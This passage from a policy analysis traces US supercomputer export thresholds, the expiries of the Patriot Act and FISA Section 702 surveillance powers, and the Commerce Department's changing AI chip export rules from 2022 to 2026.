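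The increase from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS drew the same complaint, and GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) called for more thorough analysis. The administration argued, according to IT World Canada, that other countries would sell such machines if the United States did not. In its report to Congress, the administration predicted that powerful computers would flood the market in early 2002, mainly machines with up to 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors.

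Under the two-bound test, GAO asked about the upper bound and the administration answered about the lower one. That answer is sufficient if it is correct, because once anyone can buy a machine, knowing what a weapons designer could do with it doesn't make the control more effective. But the 2002 decision relied on a prediction about machines that were only just reaching the market, and without a definition of "widely available" Congress had no agreed way to check it. The military analysis would also have shown which uses the United States was giving up, and whether it needed another way to protect them.

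GAO doubted that any limit on single machines could work. In December 2000, another GAO report titled *Export Controls* called the system ineffective because countries of concern could link many uncontrolled computers together. For example, sixteen of the best ordinary desktops of 2004, at 12,000 MTOPS each, together had a theoretical power slightly above the 190,000 MTOPS limit. Linked computers lose some of that power in communicating with each other, and some military tasks cannot run on them at all, but many can.

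In January 2001, President Clinton had similarly said that he supported ending the controls because there was no meaningful standard. He kept them because the 1997 act required it, but advised his successor to seek repeal. The House rejected repeal in May 2003 by 217 votes to 207. Defenders of the old measure argued that an imperfect standard was better than none.

### Replacing the unit

Raising the threshold took months, but replacing MTOPS, the unit it was measured in, took more than a decade from the first serious criticism. Goodman and colleagues described the weaknesses of MTOPS in 1995, and in 2000 and 2001 GAO and two other bodies recommended abandoning it. The government reviewed its own computing needs in 2004 and proposed a new unit to its international partners in April 2005. They agreed to it that December.

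The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) gives the reasons for replacing MTOPS. The measure counted simple multimedia operations that cheap processors had come to perform very fast, so it could overstate their scientific computing power by up to a factor of two. It also treated clusters of ordinary processors much like *vector* supercomputers, specialized machines that apply one instruction to many numbers at once and have greater military value.

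The new measure, *adjusted peak performance*, counts only high-precision arithmetic and multiplies the result by 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others. The limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops (trillions of operations per second), so a vector machine needed a license above a peak of about 0.83 teraflops and a non-vector machine above 2.5. Officials chose this level partly because Chinese clusters on the public list of the world's fastest computers already had comparable power. This was the lower-bound test again, although the review had also examined how the Defense and Energy departments used such machines. GAO still found the justification incomplete, according to the title of its June 2006 letter, which LegiStorm lists.

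For related software and technology, the partner countries set a limit of 0.04 based on manufacturers' forecasts of the chips they would make by the end of 2007. This at least tried to anticipate the market, but it made the limit depend directly on companies' product plans.

Other old thresholds survived because nobody was responsible for them. One antiterrorism control still began at 6 MTOPS, roughly the power of Intel's 386, a 1980s personal computer chip. Officials converted the figure to 0.00001 weighted teraflops and kept it. Another passage exempted controlled computers of up to 500 MTOPS from a special licensing procedure. The exemption had no effect after the general control level rose to 2,000 MTOPS in 1998, but it stayed in the rules, and the bureau admitted having "repeatedly overlooked" the figure. The 1997 notification rule still appears in the U.S. Code with its 2,000 MTOPS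 threshold, 20 years after the government stopped using the unit.

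## Surveillance powers with expiry dates: the Patriot Act and Section 702

The supercomputer limits had no end date, but since 2001 Congress has put expiry dates on some of the government's most intrusive surveillance powers. Members have therefore had to vote repeatedly on whether to keep them.

Three powers linked to the Patriot Act expired in March 2020, and Section 702, a much larger program for collecting foreigners' communications, expired on June 12, 2026. The surveillance did not stop immediately in either case, because both laws let some existing authority continue.

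### The Patriot Act

Congress passed the Patriot Act in October 2001, six weeks after the September 11 attacks, and set 16 of its surveillance sections to expire at the end of 2005. In March 2006, after two short extensions, it made 14 of them permanent. For most of the act, then, the sunset clause forced one decision and disappeared. Congress set new dates for the other two sections and for a third power that it had added in 2004:

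- *Roving wiretaps* let investigators follow a target who keeps changing phones without getting a new court order for each one.
- *Section 215* let the FBI obtain court orders for business records relevant to terrorism and espionage investigations.
- The *lone wolf* provision allowed surveillance of foreigners suspected of terrorism who had no known link to a foreign group or government.

Congress extended all three in 2010 and 2011 without changing them. At the time, the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Section 215 to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, under a secret interpretation of the law. The public learned of this only in 2013, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents about it.

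The powers were next due to expire on June 1, 2015. They lapsed briefly before Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which restored them until December 2019 but ended the bulk collection. The leaks probably mattered more than the deadline, since the same kind of deadline had changed nothing in 2011, but the deadline gave critics a vote that congressional leaders could not avoid.

After one more extension, the three powers expired on March 15, 2020. The House and Senate passed different renewal bills, but President Trump threatened a veto and the House dropped the matter. The old rules still apply, with no time limit, to any investigation that began before that date, so the FBI could in principle use the expired powers in 2026 for a case it opened in 2019.

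### Section 702 and its renewals

In 2008, Congress added Section 702 to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978. FISA ordinarily requires the government to get an order from a special court, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, for each person it wants to monitor. Under Section 702, the court instead approves general procedures once a year, and the agencies choose the targets themselves. They can then compel American phone and internet companies to hand over the targets' communications.

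Section 702 targets must be foreigners abroad. WYSU's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026) puts their number at nearly 350,000 a year. Some of them are in touch with Americans, whose calls and emails end up in the same databases, and the FBI can search these for an American's name without a warrant. Critics call this a backdoor search. Intelligence officials reply that the government has already collected the material lawfully, and that requiring a warrant to look at it would slow urgent work.

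Congress has renewed the power seven times, counting short extensions:

| Renewed | New expiry date | Length | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2012 | December 31, 2017 | 5 years | None |
| December 2017 | January 19, 2018 | 19 days | None |
| January 2018 | December 31, 2023 | Almost 6 years | Rules for searches; a court order for the FBI to read results about Americans in some criminal cases |
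| December 2023 | April 19, 2024 | Under 4 months | None |
| April 2024 | April 20, 2026 | 2 years | Limits on FBI searches; more companies obliged to help |
| April 2026 | April 30, 2026 | 10 days | None |
| April 2026 | June 12, 2026 | 43 days (widely reported as 45) | None |

The main renewals of Section 702 used to last at least five years. House Speaker Mike Johnson shortened the last one, according to *Mum's the Word on FISA Section 702 Reauthorization* (Marquis, 2025).

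The 2024 renewal contained the most substantial reforms, but it also expanded the program. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* (2026) explains that the renewal banned FBI searches designed only to find evidence of a crime, with some exceptions. It greatly widened the range of businesses that must assist, because courts had ruled that one unnamed company fell outside the old definition. Mark Warner, then chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, promised to narrow the new definition, but that effort failed. The email company Proton notes that an amendment that would have required warrants for searches about Americans failed in the House on a 212 to 212 tie.

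### The votes of 2026

Trump wanted an 18-month renewal with no changes. Early on April 17, about 20 House Republicans joined most Democrats to block it, and a five-year version with some reforms also failed. Shortly after 2 a.m., the House agreed to a ten-day extension.

On April 29 the House passed a three-year renewal by 235 to 191, with 42 Democrats in favor and 22 Republicans against, according to *House extends a controversial spy tool* (The Public's Radio, 2026). The bill would have required FBI agents to get a lawyer's approval before searching for an American, and would have made deliberate misuse punishable by up to five years in prison. But Republican hardliners had attached a ban on a government digital currency, which made the bill unacceptable to the Senate. The next day, hours before the deadline, both houses agreed to the extension to June 12.

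In June the dispute shifted to Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a housing official with no known national security experience, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats refused to support any extension until Trump withdrew the choice. A Senate motion to take up a renewal failed 47 to 52 on June 5, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Fails to Advance Spy Powers Tool Before Leaving DC* (2026). On June 11 the House rejected a three-week extension 198 to 218. The extension needed a two-thirds majority under the fast procedure leaders had chosen but did not get even half the votes, and Section 702 expired the next day.

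### Why collection did not stop

The 2008 law contains a transition clause, under which any "order, authorization, or directive" already issued stays in effect until its own expiry date. From the account in the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the sequence is as follows:

1. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence submit a *certification*, which sets out the program's procedures, to the surveillance court.
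2. The court approves it for up to a year. The latest approval dates from March 17, 2026.
3. The government sends companies directives ordering them to assist.
4. If the statute expires, the approval and the directives remain valid for the rest of their term, and the court can still enforce them.
5. After that, the government generally needs a separate court order for each target.

Surveillance under Section 702 can continue until March 2027, nine months after the statute expired. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves procedures without seeing a list of targets' names, so agencies can presumably keep adding targets until then.

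Some lawmakers worried that companies would stop cooperating. The Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026) calls this a red herring. A company that refuses a valid directive risks fines of at least $250,000 a day, while one that obeys keeps its legal immunity. Yahoo tested a similar clause in 2008, after the law that preceded Section 702 had expired, and the surveillance court ordered the company to comply. Companies have so far kept cooperating, as the Brennan Center expected. The Washington Examiner's *Cellphone companies still collecting surveillance data on foreign threats despite FISA lapse* quotes an unnamed House Republican who complains that their cooperation makes the law very difficult to renew.

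A continuing authorization of this kind avoids a problem that the lapsed export control statute raised, because a missed deadline causes no sudden gap that the president must declare an emergency to prevent. It also has a definite end, unlike the exception for old Patriot Act investigations. But the government can extend the program further by choosing when to seek approval. *Congress Again Approaches Deadline for Extending FISA 702 Authorities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, notes that officials have previously sought fresh approval shortly before the statute was due to expire. With the approval of March 2026, the program could run for almost 11 months past the original April deadline. A drafter who wants a three-month grace period should therefore write three months into the law rather than tie the period to an approval that the agency can renew.

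### After the expiry

Before the deadline, Johnson had warned that about 65 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing depended on the program, but the urgency faded within weeks. By mid-July, according to Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone* (2026), House discussions had stalled and lawmakers had turned to other bills. Trump had meanwhile said he would not approve a renewal unless Congress also passed his voter ID and election bill.

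The dispute over Pulte ended on July 28, when the Senate confirmed Jay Clayton, a federal prosecutor, as the permanent director. Several senators said they were ready to vote for renewal once he took office. But Warner, who had called a lapse dangerous, now said renewal was less urgent than Democrats had first thought. NOTUS's *Senate Confirms Jay Clayton as Director of National Intelligence* reported that no Senate vote was expected before September.

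Congress had still not restored Section 702 by late November. Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that Warner and Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, were pushing for renewal before the newly elected Congress takes over in January. Privacy advocates accused them of ignoring the voters. If they fail, the new Congress will have about ten weeks before the court's approval runs out.

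### What the deadlines achieved

Brookings calls the expiry date a "forcing function" that makes Congress hold public hearings and gives the agencies a reason to follow the rules between renewals. The FBI's record offers some support. Its searches about Americans fell from about 57,000 in 2023 to 7,400 in 2025, according to Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board figures summarized by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. The board, an independent federal agency, also found that the FBI followed the newest search rules 98.5 percent of the time. The surveillance court and the Justice Department's inspector general both gave the 2024 reforms part of the credit.

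These figures may make the FBI's record look better than it was. Its agents also used a filter tool that let them pick out the communications of people in contact with a target. The Justice Department later decided that this counted as searching, and the FBI switched the tool off. Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center, told Congress that nobody had tracked these searches, so their number is unknown. The board also worried that agents had become reluctant to make searches they were allowed to make.

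It is harder to credit the deadlines with disclosure. In its decision of March 17, the surveillance court reportedly told agencies to rebuild their filter tools to follow the search rules. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat who has long sought limits on surveillance, wanted the secret decision released before Congress voted on a long renewal. When the Senate passed the April 30 extension, he obtained a letter from the Intelligence Committee's two leaders telling the administration that they expected publication within 15 days. *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate* (2026), from the senator's office, presents this as a commitment, but the administration had not made it. On June 3, Wyden (2026) told colleagues that officials had refused. The law's ordinary 180-day limit gave them until mid-September, three months after the expiry date. A sunset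 clause would work better if the same law required the relevant evidence to be public some months before the vote.

The deadlines also produced warnings of disaster. Former intelligence officials had warned of "a self-inflicted national security calamity", and in June 2026 the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, said that anyone who voted against the three-week extension was voting to undermine national security. Tim Burchett, a Republican from Tennessee, told Fox News (2026) that he was "tired of hearing people are going to die". Most of the collection never stopped, so the quiet summer does not show that the warnings were false, though they were wrong about the date.

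Members of Congress made little use of evidence about what the Section 702 program achieves. Its defenders credit it with helping to disrupt terrorist plots and to kill the al-Qaida leader Ayman al-Zawahri in 2022, and the oversight board found that it "remains highly valuable". The defenders' favorite statistic was the share of the president's briefing that relies on the program. This shows that analysts use the material heavily, but it hardly bears on the main reform, a warrant rule for searches about Americans, which would still allow the collection of foreigners' messages. Congress needed to know how often such a rule would have delayed or prevented an important discovery.

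On June 6, only six days before the expiry, the chairmen of the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees asked the administration which targets it might lose without the law and how else it could monitor them. They also asked it to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. A scheduled review could have answered both basic questions a year earlier. The 2024 act did create a commission to study FISA reform, but according to The Record, it was slow to get started.

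Such problems lead some supporters to want no expiry date at all. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law (2026), at the University of Pennsylvania, argues for making Section 702 permanent and points out that the April deadline fell during a US military campaign against Iran. An expiry date can arrive at a bad moment, but permanence also has a drawback, since critics of the 14 Patriot Act sections that became permanent in 2006 have had no guaranteed vote on them for 20 years.

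### Does an extension help reform more than an expiry?

In April, Wyden could have blocked the ten-day extension with a single objection, because the Senate was passing it without a recorded vote. He said he let it through at the request of several of the House Republicans who had blocked the longer renewal, because it would help them negotiate. The extension "makes reform more likely and expiration makes reform less likely", he said, according to The New York Times' *Congress punts on surveillance powers after failing to authorize a long-term extension* (2026).

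He seems to think that supporters of a power will trade reforms for votes only while they fear losing it. The House bill of April 29, which set modest new limits, came 12 days after the extension, and Congress passed no reform in the five months after the expiry. This fits his argument, though the second extension lasted six weeks and produced no reform either. Republican leaders still refused to allow votes on the main reform bills, as the privacy group EPIC complained in *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026).

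By June, however, Wyden had objected to two short extensions in the Senate, according to ASA's *FISA Section 702 Lapses as Congress and White House Clash Over Extension* (2026), a trade association newsletter. His two positions are consistent if an extension is worth having only when critics get something in return. In April they got negotiating time and the promise of a court opinion, but by June they had seen neither reform nor the opinion.

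The transition clause also weakens Wyden's April argument. Critics usually fear an expiry because the public will blame them for whatever happens next, and a frightened Congress may then restore the power without limits. Because collection would continue until March 2027, critics could let the statute expire at little risk, but supporters also had little to fear and so had less reason to offer concessions. The pressure Wyden wanted to use in April should return in early 2027, when the surveillance itself is due to stop.

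## Adjusting AI chip controls by agency rule, 2022 to 2026

Section 702 expired because Congress could not agree on a renewal. Changes to AI chip controls rarely require Congress to act, because BIS, the agency that runs the controls, can tighten or loosen them itself. It can publish a rule, write to a single company, or tell its licensing officers to judge applications differently. BIS and its superiors made 11 major changes in these ways between October 2022 and November 2026. Most took effect within days of publication, but few were responses to evidence about how fast AI was advancing.

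### The agency's instruments

Most federal agencies must publish a proposed rule, take comments and then wait before the final rule takes effect. ECRA exempts the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) from all three steps, as its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) explains. BIS therefore usually issues an *interim final rule*, which takes effect before the agency collects public comments. In the supercomputer era, by contrast, the president had to wait 180 days, and later 60, to raise the notification level.

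| Instrument | What it does | When it takes effect | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim final rule | Changes the control list, the countries covered or the license conditions | Often on publication | The new rule continues, whether or not BIS answers the comments |
| Company letter | Tells one company that it needs a license for certain products or buyers | On receipt | The requirement continues until BIS withdraws it |
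| Change of review policy | Moves applications between presumed denial, case-by-case judgment and presumed approval | On publication | The new policy continues |
| Entity List addition | Requires a license for sales to a named foreign company | On publication, after a committee vote | The company stays on the list |
| Temporary general license | Permits some restricted trade until a set date | On publication | The permission ends and the restriction applies |
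| 0Y521 classification | Controls an item that no existing entry describes | On publication | The control ends after a year unless BIS extends it or writes a permanent entry |
| Stay | Suspends a rule for a set period | On publication | The rule returns |

Temporary general licenses, 0Y521 classifications and stays all have end dates, but only a 0Y521 classification makes a restriction end by default. When a temporary general license or a stay runs out, trade becomes more restricted.

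BIS created that class in 2012 to control new technologies before it had drafted a proper entry for them. In January 2020 it used the class for software that trains neural networks to find objects in satellite images. Exporters needed a license to send the software anywhere except Canada. The control would have ended a year later, but BIS renewed it in January 2021. BIS can't use the class for today's AI chips because entry 3A090 already describes them, but it might suit a new kind of AI software.

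Company letters are the least visible instrument because BIS does not publish them. The public usually learns of one when the company warns its investors. In August 2022, Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, disclosed that officials had told it to get licenses before selling its A100 and H100 chips in China. The general rule followed about six weeks later. Letters can also bring a deadline forward. New chip limits were due to take effect on November 17, 2023, but Nvidia reported that officials had applied them to its products on October 23. This gave Chinese buyers over three weeks less to stock up.

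The Entity List's voting rules make it easier to add companies than to remove them. According to a December 2024 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, adds companies by majority vote. The committee must be unanimous to remove a company or change its entry, so a single department can keep a company listed indefinitely. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026) counts 143 additions and one removal in 2025. In the first half of 2026, during a trade truce with China, BIS made no changes to the list.

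### The rules of October 2022 and October 2023

The October 2022 rule required a license to sell the most powerful AI chips to China, and applications faced a presumption of denial. Officials said they wanted to stop China from using such chips to modernize its military. A chip needed a license only if it reached two limits. The first was a computing power of 4,800 on the scale that BIS now calls *total processing performance* (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The second was a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips.

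Nvidia designed the H800 for China to stay under the second limit. The chip had the same TPP as the H100, about 15,800, but exchanged data more slowly, so it needed no license.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the data speed limit, so any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a license, and it set lower limits for small chips with high computing power for their area. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gave the aim as "further restricting China's ability to obtain critical technologies" for its military. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* reports that BIS added two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, to the Entity List at the same time.

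The 2023 rule also contained a temporary general license, which let some American and allied companies keep sending less sensitive items to manufacturers in China to make products for sale outside China. The license expired at the end of 2025. The chip limits in the same rule had no end date.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

On January 13, 2025, the outgoing Biden administration announced a much broader rule, the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a license to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions for trusted buyers and countries. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* notes that it also covered the trained parameters of the largest closed AI models. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* reports that the official aim was to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying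 countries and companies that accepted certain safeguards.

Exporters were due to comply with most of the rule from May 15, 2025. On May 13, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it planned to rescind and replace the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. Officials said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries. Morrison Foerster notes that industry and US partners had protested against it.

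A press release does not repeal a regulation, so the rule formally stayed in force. According to the law firm Pillsbury, companies had to decide for themselves how much legal risk to take. It was also unclear whether parts of the rule that repeated older BIS guidance still applied. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) whether the press release itself counted as a rule, in which case the department would have had to submit it to Congress. GAO (2026) took up the question the following spring.

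BIS sent a replacement to the White House for review in February 2026, as Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026) reported. BIS promised in its regulatory plan to formally rescind the rule by the end of September, but did not rescind most of it until November 19, 2026, 18 months after the press release. It kept an exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of US controls over foreign-made chips that depend on American technology.

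The Diffusion Rule thus never took practical effect, but it remained in the regulations for 22 months. Anyone planning a data center in Malaysia in early 2025 expected to need a license, heard in May that they would not need one, and learned in November 2026 that licenses were required after all.

### The H20 ban and its reversal

After the October 2023 rule, Nvidia designed the H20 for China. Its TPP of 2,368 was well below the 4,800 threshold, but its fast memory made it good at running trained AI models. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that worked through problems at length before answering, and critics of the H20 argued that chips for running models now mattered much more.

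On April 9, 2025, officials told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 in China. According to the company's disclosure, they cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge that quarter for inventory and commitments it could no longer use.

About three months later, Nvidia said the government had assured it that licenses would be granted. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to talks in which the United States sought rare-earth magnets from China. He also argued that selling China weaker chips would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. In August, President Trump said Nvidia would give the government 15 percent of its revenue from these sales.

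The chip had not changed in those three months, and officials did not claim that the supercomputer risk had passed. The reversal did not fully restore the market, because Chinese authorities began to discourage companies from buying the H20. Even a ban of a few months can have effects that the agency can't undo.

### The Affiliates Rule

Companies on the Entity List could avoid its restrictions by buying through unlisted subsidiaries. On September 29, 2025, BIS's Affiliates Rule extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies. The rule's official purpose was to stop this evasion. It could add thousands of companies to the controls without a committee vote on any of them.

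The Affiliates Rule was in force for six weeks. China announced broad export controls on rare earths on October 9, and Trump met President Xi Jinping in South Korea at the end of the month. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*, the United States then suspended the rule for a year. In exchange, China suspended its new controls and agreed to license exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users.

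The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) set the suspension to end on November 9, 2026, "absent a future extension". A suspension suits such a bargain better than repeal because the restriction returns unless officials act, which gives the other side a reason to keep its promises.

BIS filed the extension at 4:15 p.m. on Thursday, November 5, and it took effect the following Monday, the day the old stay was due to end. It lasts only two months, to January 10, 2027, and BIS gave no reason in the document. BIS also did not consider the public comments on the original rule, leaving them for future rulemaking. Companies that trade with the affected subsidiaries still don't know whether they will need licenses in mid-January.

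### The H200 rule

In January 2026 BIS made it easier to export some AI chips to China without removing any from the control list. It replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. Exporters must screen their customers, and the volume of a chip shipped to China may not exceed half the volume shipped to American buyers.

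Officials justified the change by citing "the national security benefits of U.S. leadership" in AI, a reason so broad that it could equally justify a ban. Trump had announced the policy in December 2025, saying the government would receive 25 percent of the sales. Nvidia had lobbied for access to the Chinese market throughout 2025.

The scale of the reversals is easier to see by comparing the best Nvidia chips that Chinese companies could legally buy at different times. The TPP figures below are derived from Nvidia's published specifications.

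| Period | Chip | TPP | License needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, until October | H800 | about 15,800 | No |
| 2024 to April 2025 | H20 | 2,368 | No |
| April to July 2025 | None in practice | | Yes |
| July 2025 to January 2026 | H20 | 2,368 | Yes |
| From January 2026 | H200 | about 15,800 | Yes |

By this measure, the limit in early 2026 was back where it had been in early 2023, although the H200 has much better memory than the H800 and sellers now need a license. Morrison Foerster sees a clear long-term expansion of the controls, "albeit in fits and starts". BIS does cover more items, countries and companies than it used to, but the limit on the computing power of chips that Chinese buyers may receive has not clearly tightened over the long term, so the controls are only partly an example of the ratchet effect.

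The cap on sales to China in effect rises and falls with American purchases, but American demand for a chip is a poor guide to how much military or economic value China could get from it.

### The remote-access rule

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent them in other countries. BIS had said in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over the internet fell outside its regulations, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

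In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model whose benchmark scores nearly matched those of Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest systems. A White House official accused Moonshot of obtaining banned Nvidia chips illegally and of using others remotely through Thailand. A few days later, BIS's enforcement staff began listing the countries where Chinese companies rented chips. The Commerce Department had earlier shelved draft rules, including one to limit sales to Malaysia and Thailand (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*). It was unclear whether BIS had the legal power to act. The House had passed a bill to grant that power, but the Senate had not.

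The next push came from a chip-smuggling scandal. According to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang's Nvidia comeback tour takes him to a hostile Congress* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lost his post for 11 days over misconduct and then returned with Trump's support. Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026) reports that senators asked him about chips smuggled into China, Nvidia's sales to the Singapore company Megaspeed, and his undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive.

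BIS filed the remote-access rule on November 16, before those hearings. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls it the first policy response to the scandal. But Tom's Hardware had already reported, in *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers*, that officials might share such a rule with industry as early as September, so the scandal probably affected the timing more than the idea. The Information noted in *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* that the rule could help the department answer its critics.

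The remote access rule's official purpose is to stop companies from using foreign data centers to get around limits on physical chip shipments. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. The Bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons of mass destruction among the uses of AI it is meant to prevent. It calls AI "Super Intelligence" throughout, under an executive order.

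The rule requires a license to export or transfer advanced chips if the seller knows that they will go to a data center providing "significant" computing power to a company based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. It does not regulate the rental of that computing power. The license requirement also applies to chips already abroad if a data center later starts to serve such customers. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts, such as those of online shops and social media companies.

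"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. The H200 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, and

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758.

A data center can therefore provide a Chinese customer with 757 H200s before the requirement applies. That is less than 1 percent of the chips in the largest American clusters CSIS described. Running at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, 757 H200s would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the training compute above which the Diffusion Rule covered a model. So the requirement leaves room for ordinary business use and small models, but not for training a leading model.

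Like the old supercomputer limits, the fixed threshold allows fewer machines as hardware improves. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so only 333 fit under it. But the rule addresses an old weakness of those limits by counting data centers that share work over a network as one. A Chinese company could presumably still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected data centers. That would not help much with training one large model, but it would be enough to serve many users.

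The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that buyers will pass the chips on. American companies are exempt if the exporter files reports. The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

The rule came with several deadlines, but neither its summary nor its list of dates includes one for reviewing the 12,000,000 threshold. Shipments already on their way have until December 21, 2026, to arrive. Comments are due by January 19, 2027, and data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold must get a license by February 17. The comment period is the closest thing to a scheduled review, but it ends too early for comments to reflect how the rule has worked.

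### What the changes responded to

The last column below is a judgment about the main pressure behind each change, based on the timing, the reporting and the official reason.

| Change | Reason officials gave | Main pressure |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022: first chip rule | China's military modernization | General expectations about AI |
| October 2023: revised limits | Making the first rule more effective | Chips designed around the limits |
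| January 2025: Diffusion Rule | Keeping advanced AI from malicious actors | General expectations about AI |
| April 2025: H20 ban | Possible use in a Chinese supercomputer | Diversion of chips, perhaps also DeepSeek |
| May 2025: Diffusion Rule not enforced | Burden on companies, harm to foreign relations | Lobbying by companies and allies |
| July 2025: H20 ban reversed | Magnet supplies, Chinese dependence on US technology | Trade talks and lobbying |
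| September 2025: Affiliates Rule | Use of unlisted subsidiaries | Evasion |
| November 2025: Affiliates Rule stayed | Agreement with China | Trade talks |
| January 2026: H200 rule | US leadership in AI | Lobbying |
| November 2026: stay extended | None | Probably trade talks |
| November 2026: remote-access rule | Getting around limits on shipments | Evasion and scandal, after Kimi K3 |

By this count, four changes responded mainly to evasion or workarounds, three to trade talks and two to lobbying. The other two, in October 2022 and January 2025, were based on broad expectations about what AI would become. Evidence about AI progress clearly contributed to only one change, the remote-access rule, though it may also have contributed to the H20 ban.

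Kimi K3 showed how close Chinese companies had come to American ones, which bears on whether the controls work. It showed much less about when very powerful AI will arrive, the forecast that supporters most often use to justify controls. Officials did not connect any of the 11 changes to a revision of that forecast.

The H200 rule shows that chip policy is only loosely connected to AI forecasts. If the case for chip controls is that very powerful AI will arrive within a few years, a government should loosen them when it starts to expect a later date. Officials did not give that reason in January 2026, and companies generally forecast earlier dates that year. Short timelines could also favor selling, since a supporter of the rule could argue that the revenue pays for American research while it matters most. If the same forecast supports both a ban and a sale, it can't have decided the question.

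Officials may have considered AI progress without writing it down, particularly if the evidence was secret. Because motives overlap, someone else might also classify the H200 rule under trade talks. Neither point changes the result much, because a company or foreign government could not have learned from the published reasons which developments in AI would make BIS tighten or loosen its controls.

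### Speed and its price

Imposing chip controls without notice limits stockpiling. If BIS announced a ban 60 days ahead, Chinese companies would spend that time buying chips, which the government could not recall. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China despite the controls. Part of their evidence is that China's recorded server imports from Taiwan are worth 75 times Taiwan's recorded server exports to China. They acknowledge that the two governments count differently and that the figures include ordinary servers, so the gap is better evidence that diversion happens than of its scale.

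Yet the legal power to issue rules quickly has often done little to speed up the overall process. BIS took a year to close the gap that allowed H800 exports. The remote-access rule took effect three days after BIS filed it, but four months after Kimi K3 appeared and 17 years after the agency first said that cloud computing was outside its rules. Repealing most of the Diffusion Rule took 18 months, although few people in the government wanted to keep it. In each case the delay came before publication, while officials decided what to do, and ECRA's exemption does not shorten that stage.

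Companies bear much of the cost when rules change unexpectedly. Since the November rule, Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and banks have put related loans on hold. Nanos and colleagues also mention data center operators with Chinese tenants who are trying to sell their chips. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, estimates that $12.58 billion of AI cloud business has been delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to the news site AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Some of this was intended, since the rule was supposed to end large rentals to Chinese companies. The waste is in data centers that investors would have built elsewhere, or for other customers, if they had known in 2025 what the policy would be.

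Morrison Foerster sees a further risk for companies that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions. The rule makes "significant but contestable" claims about whether earlier remote access was lawful, so these companies may now worry about their past conduct as well as their current contracts.

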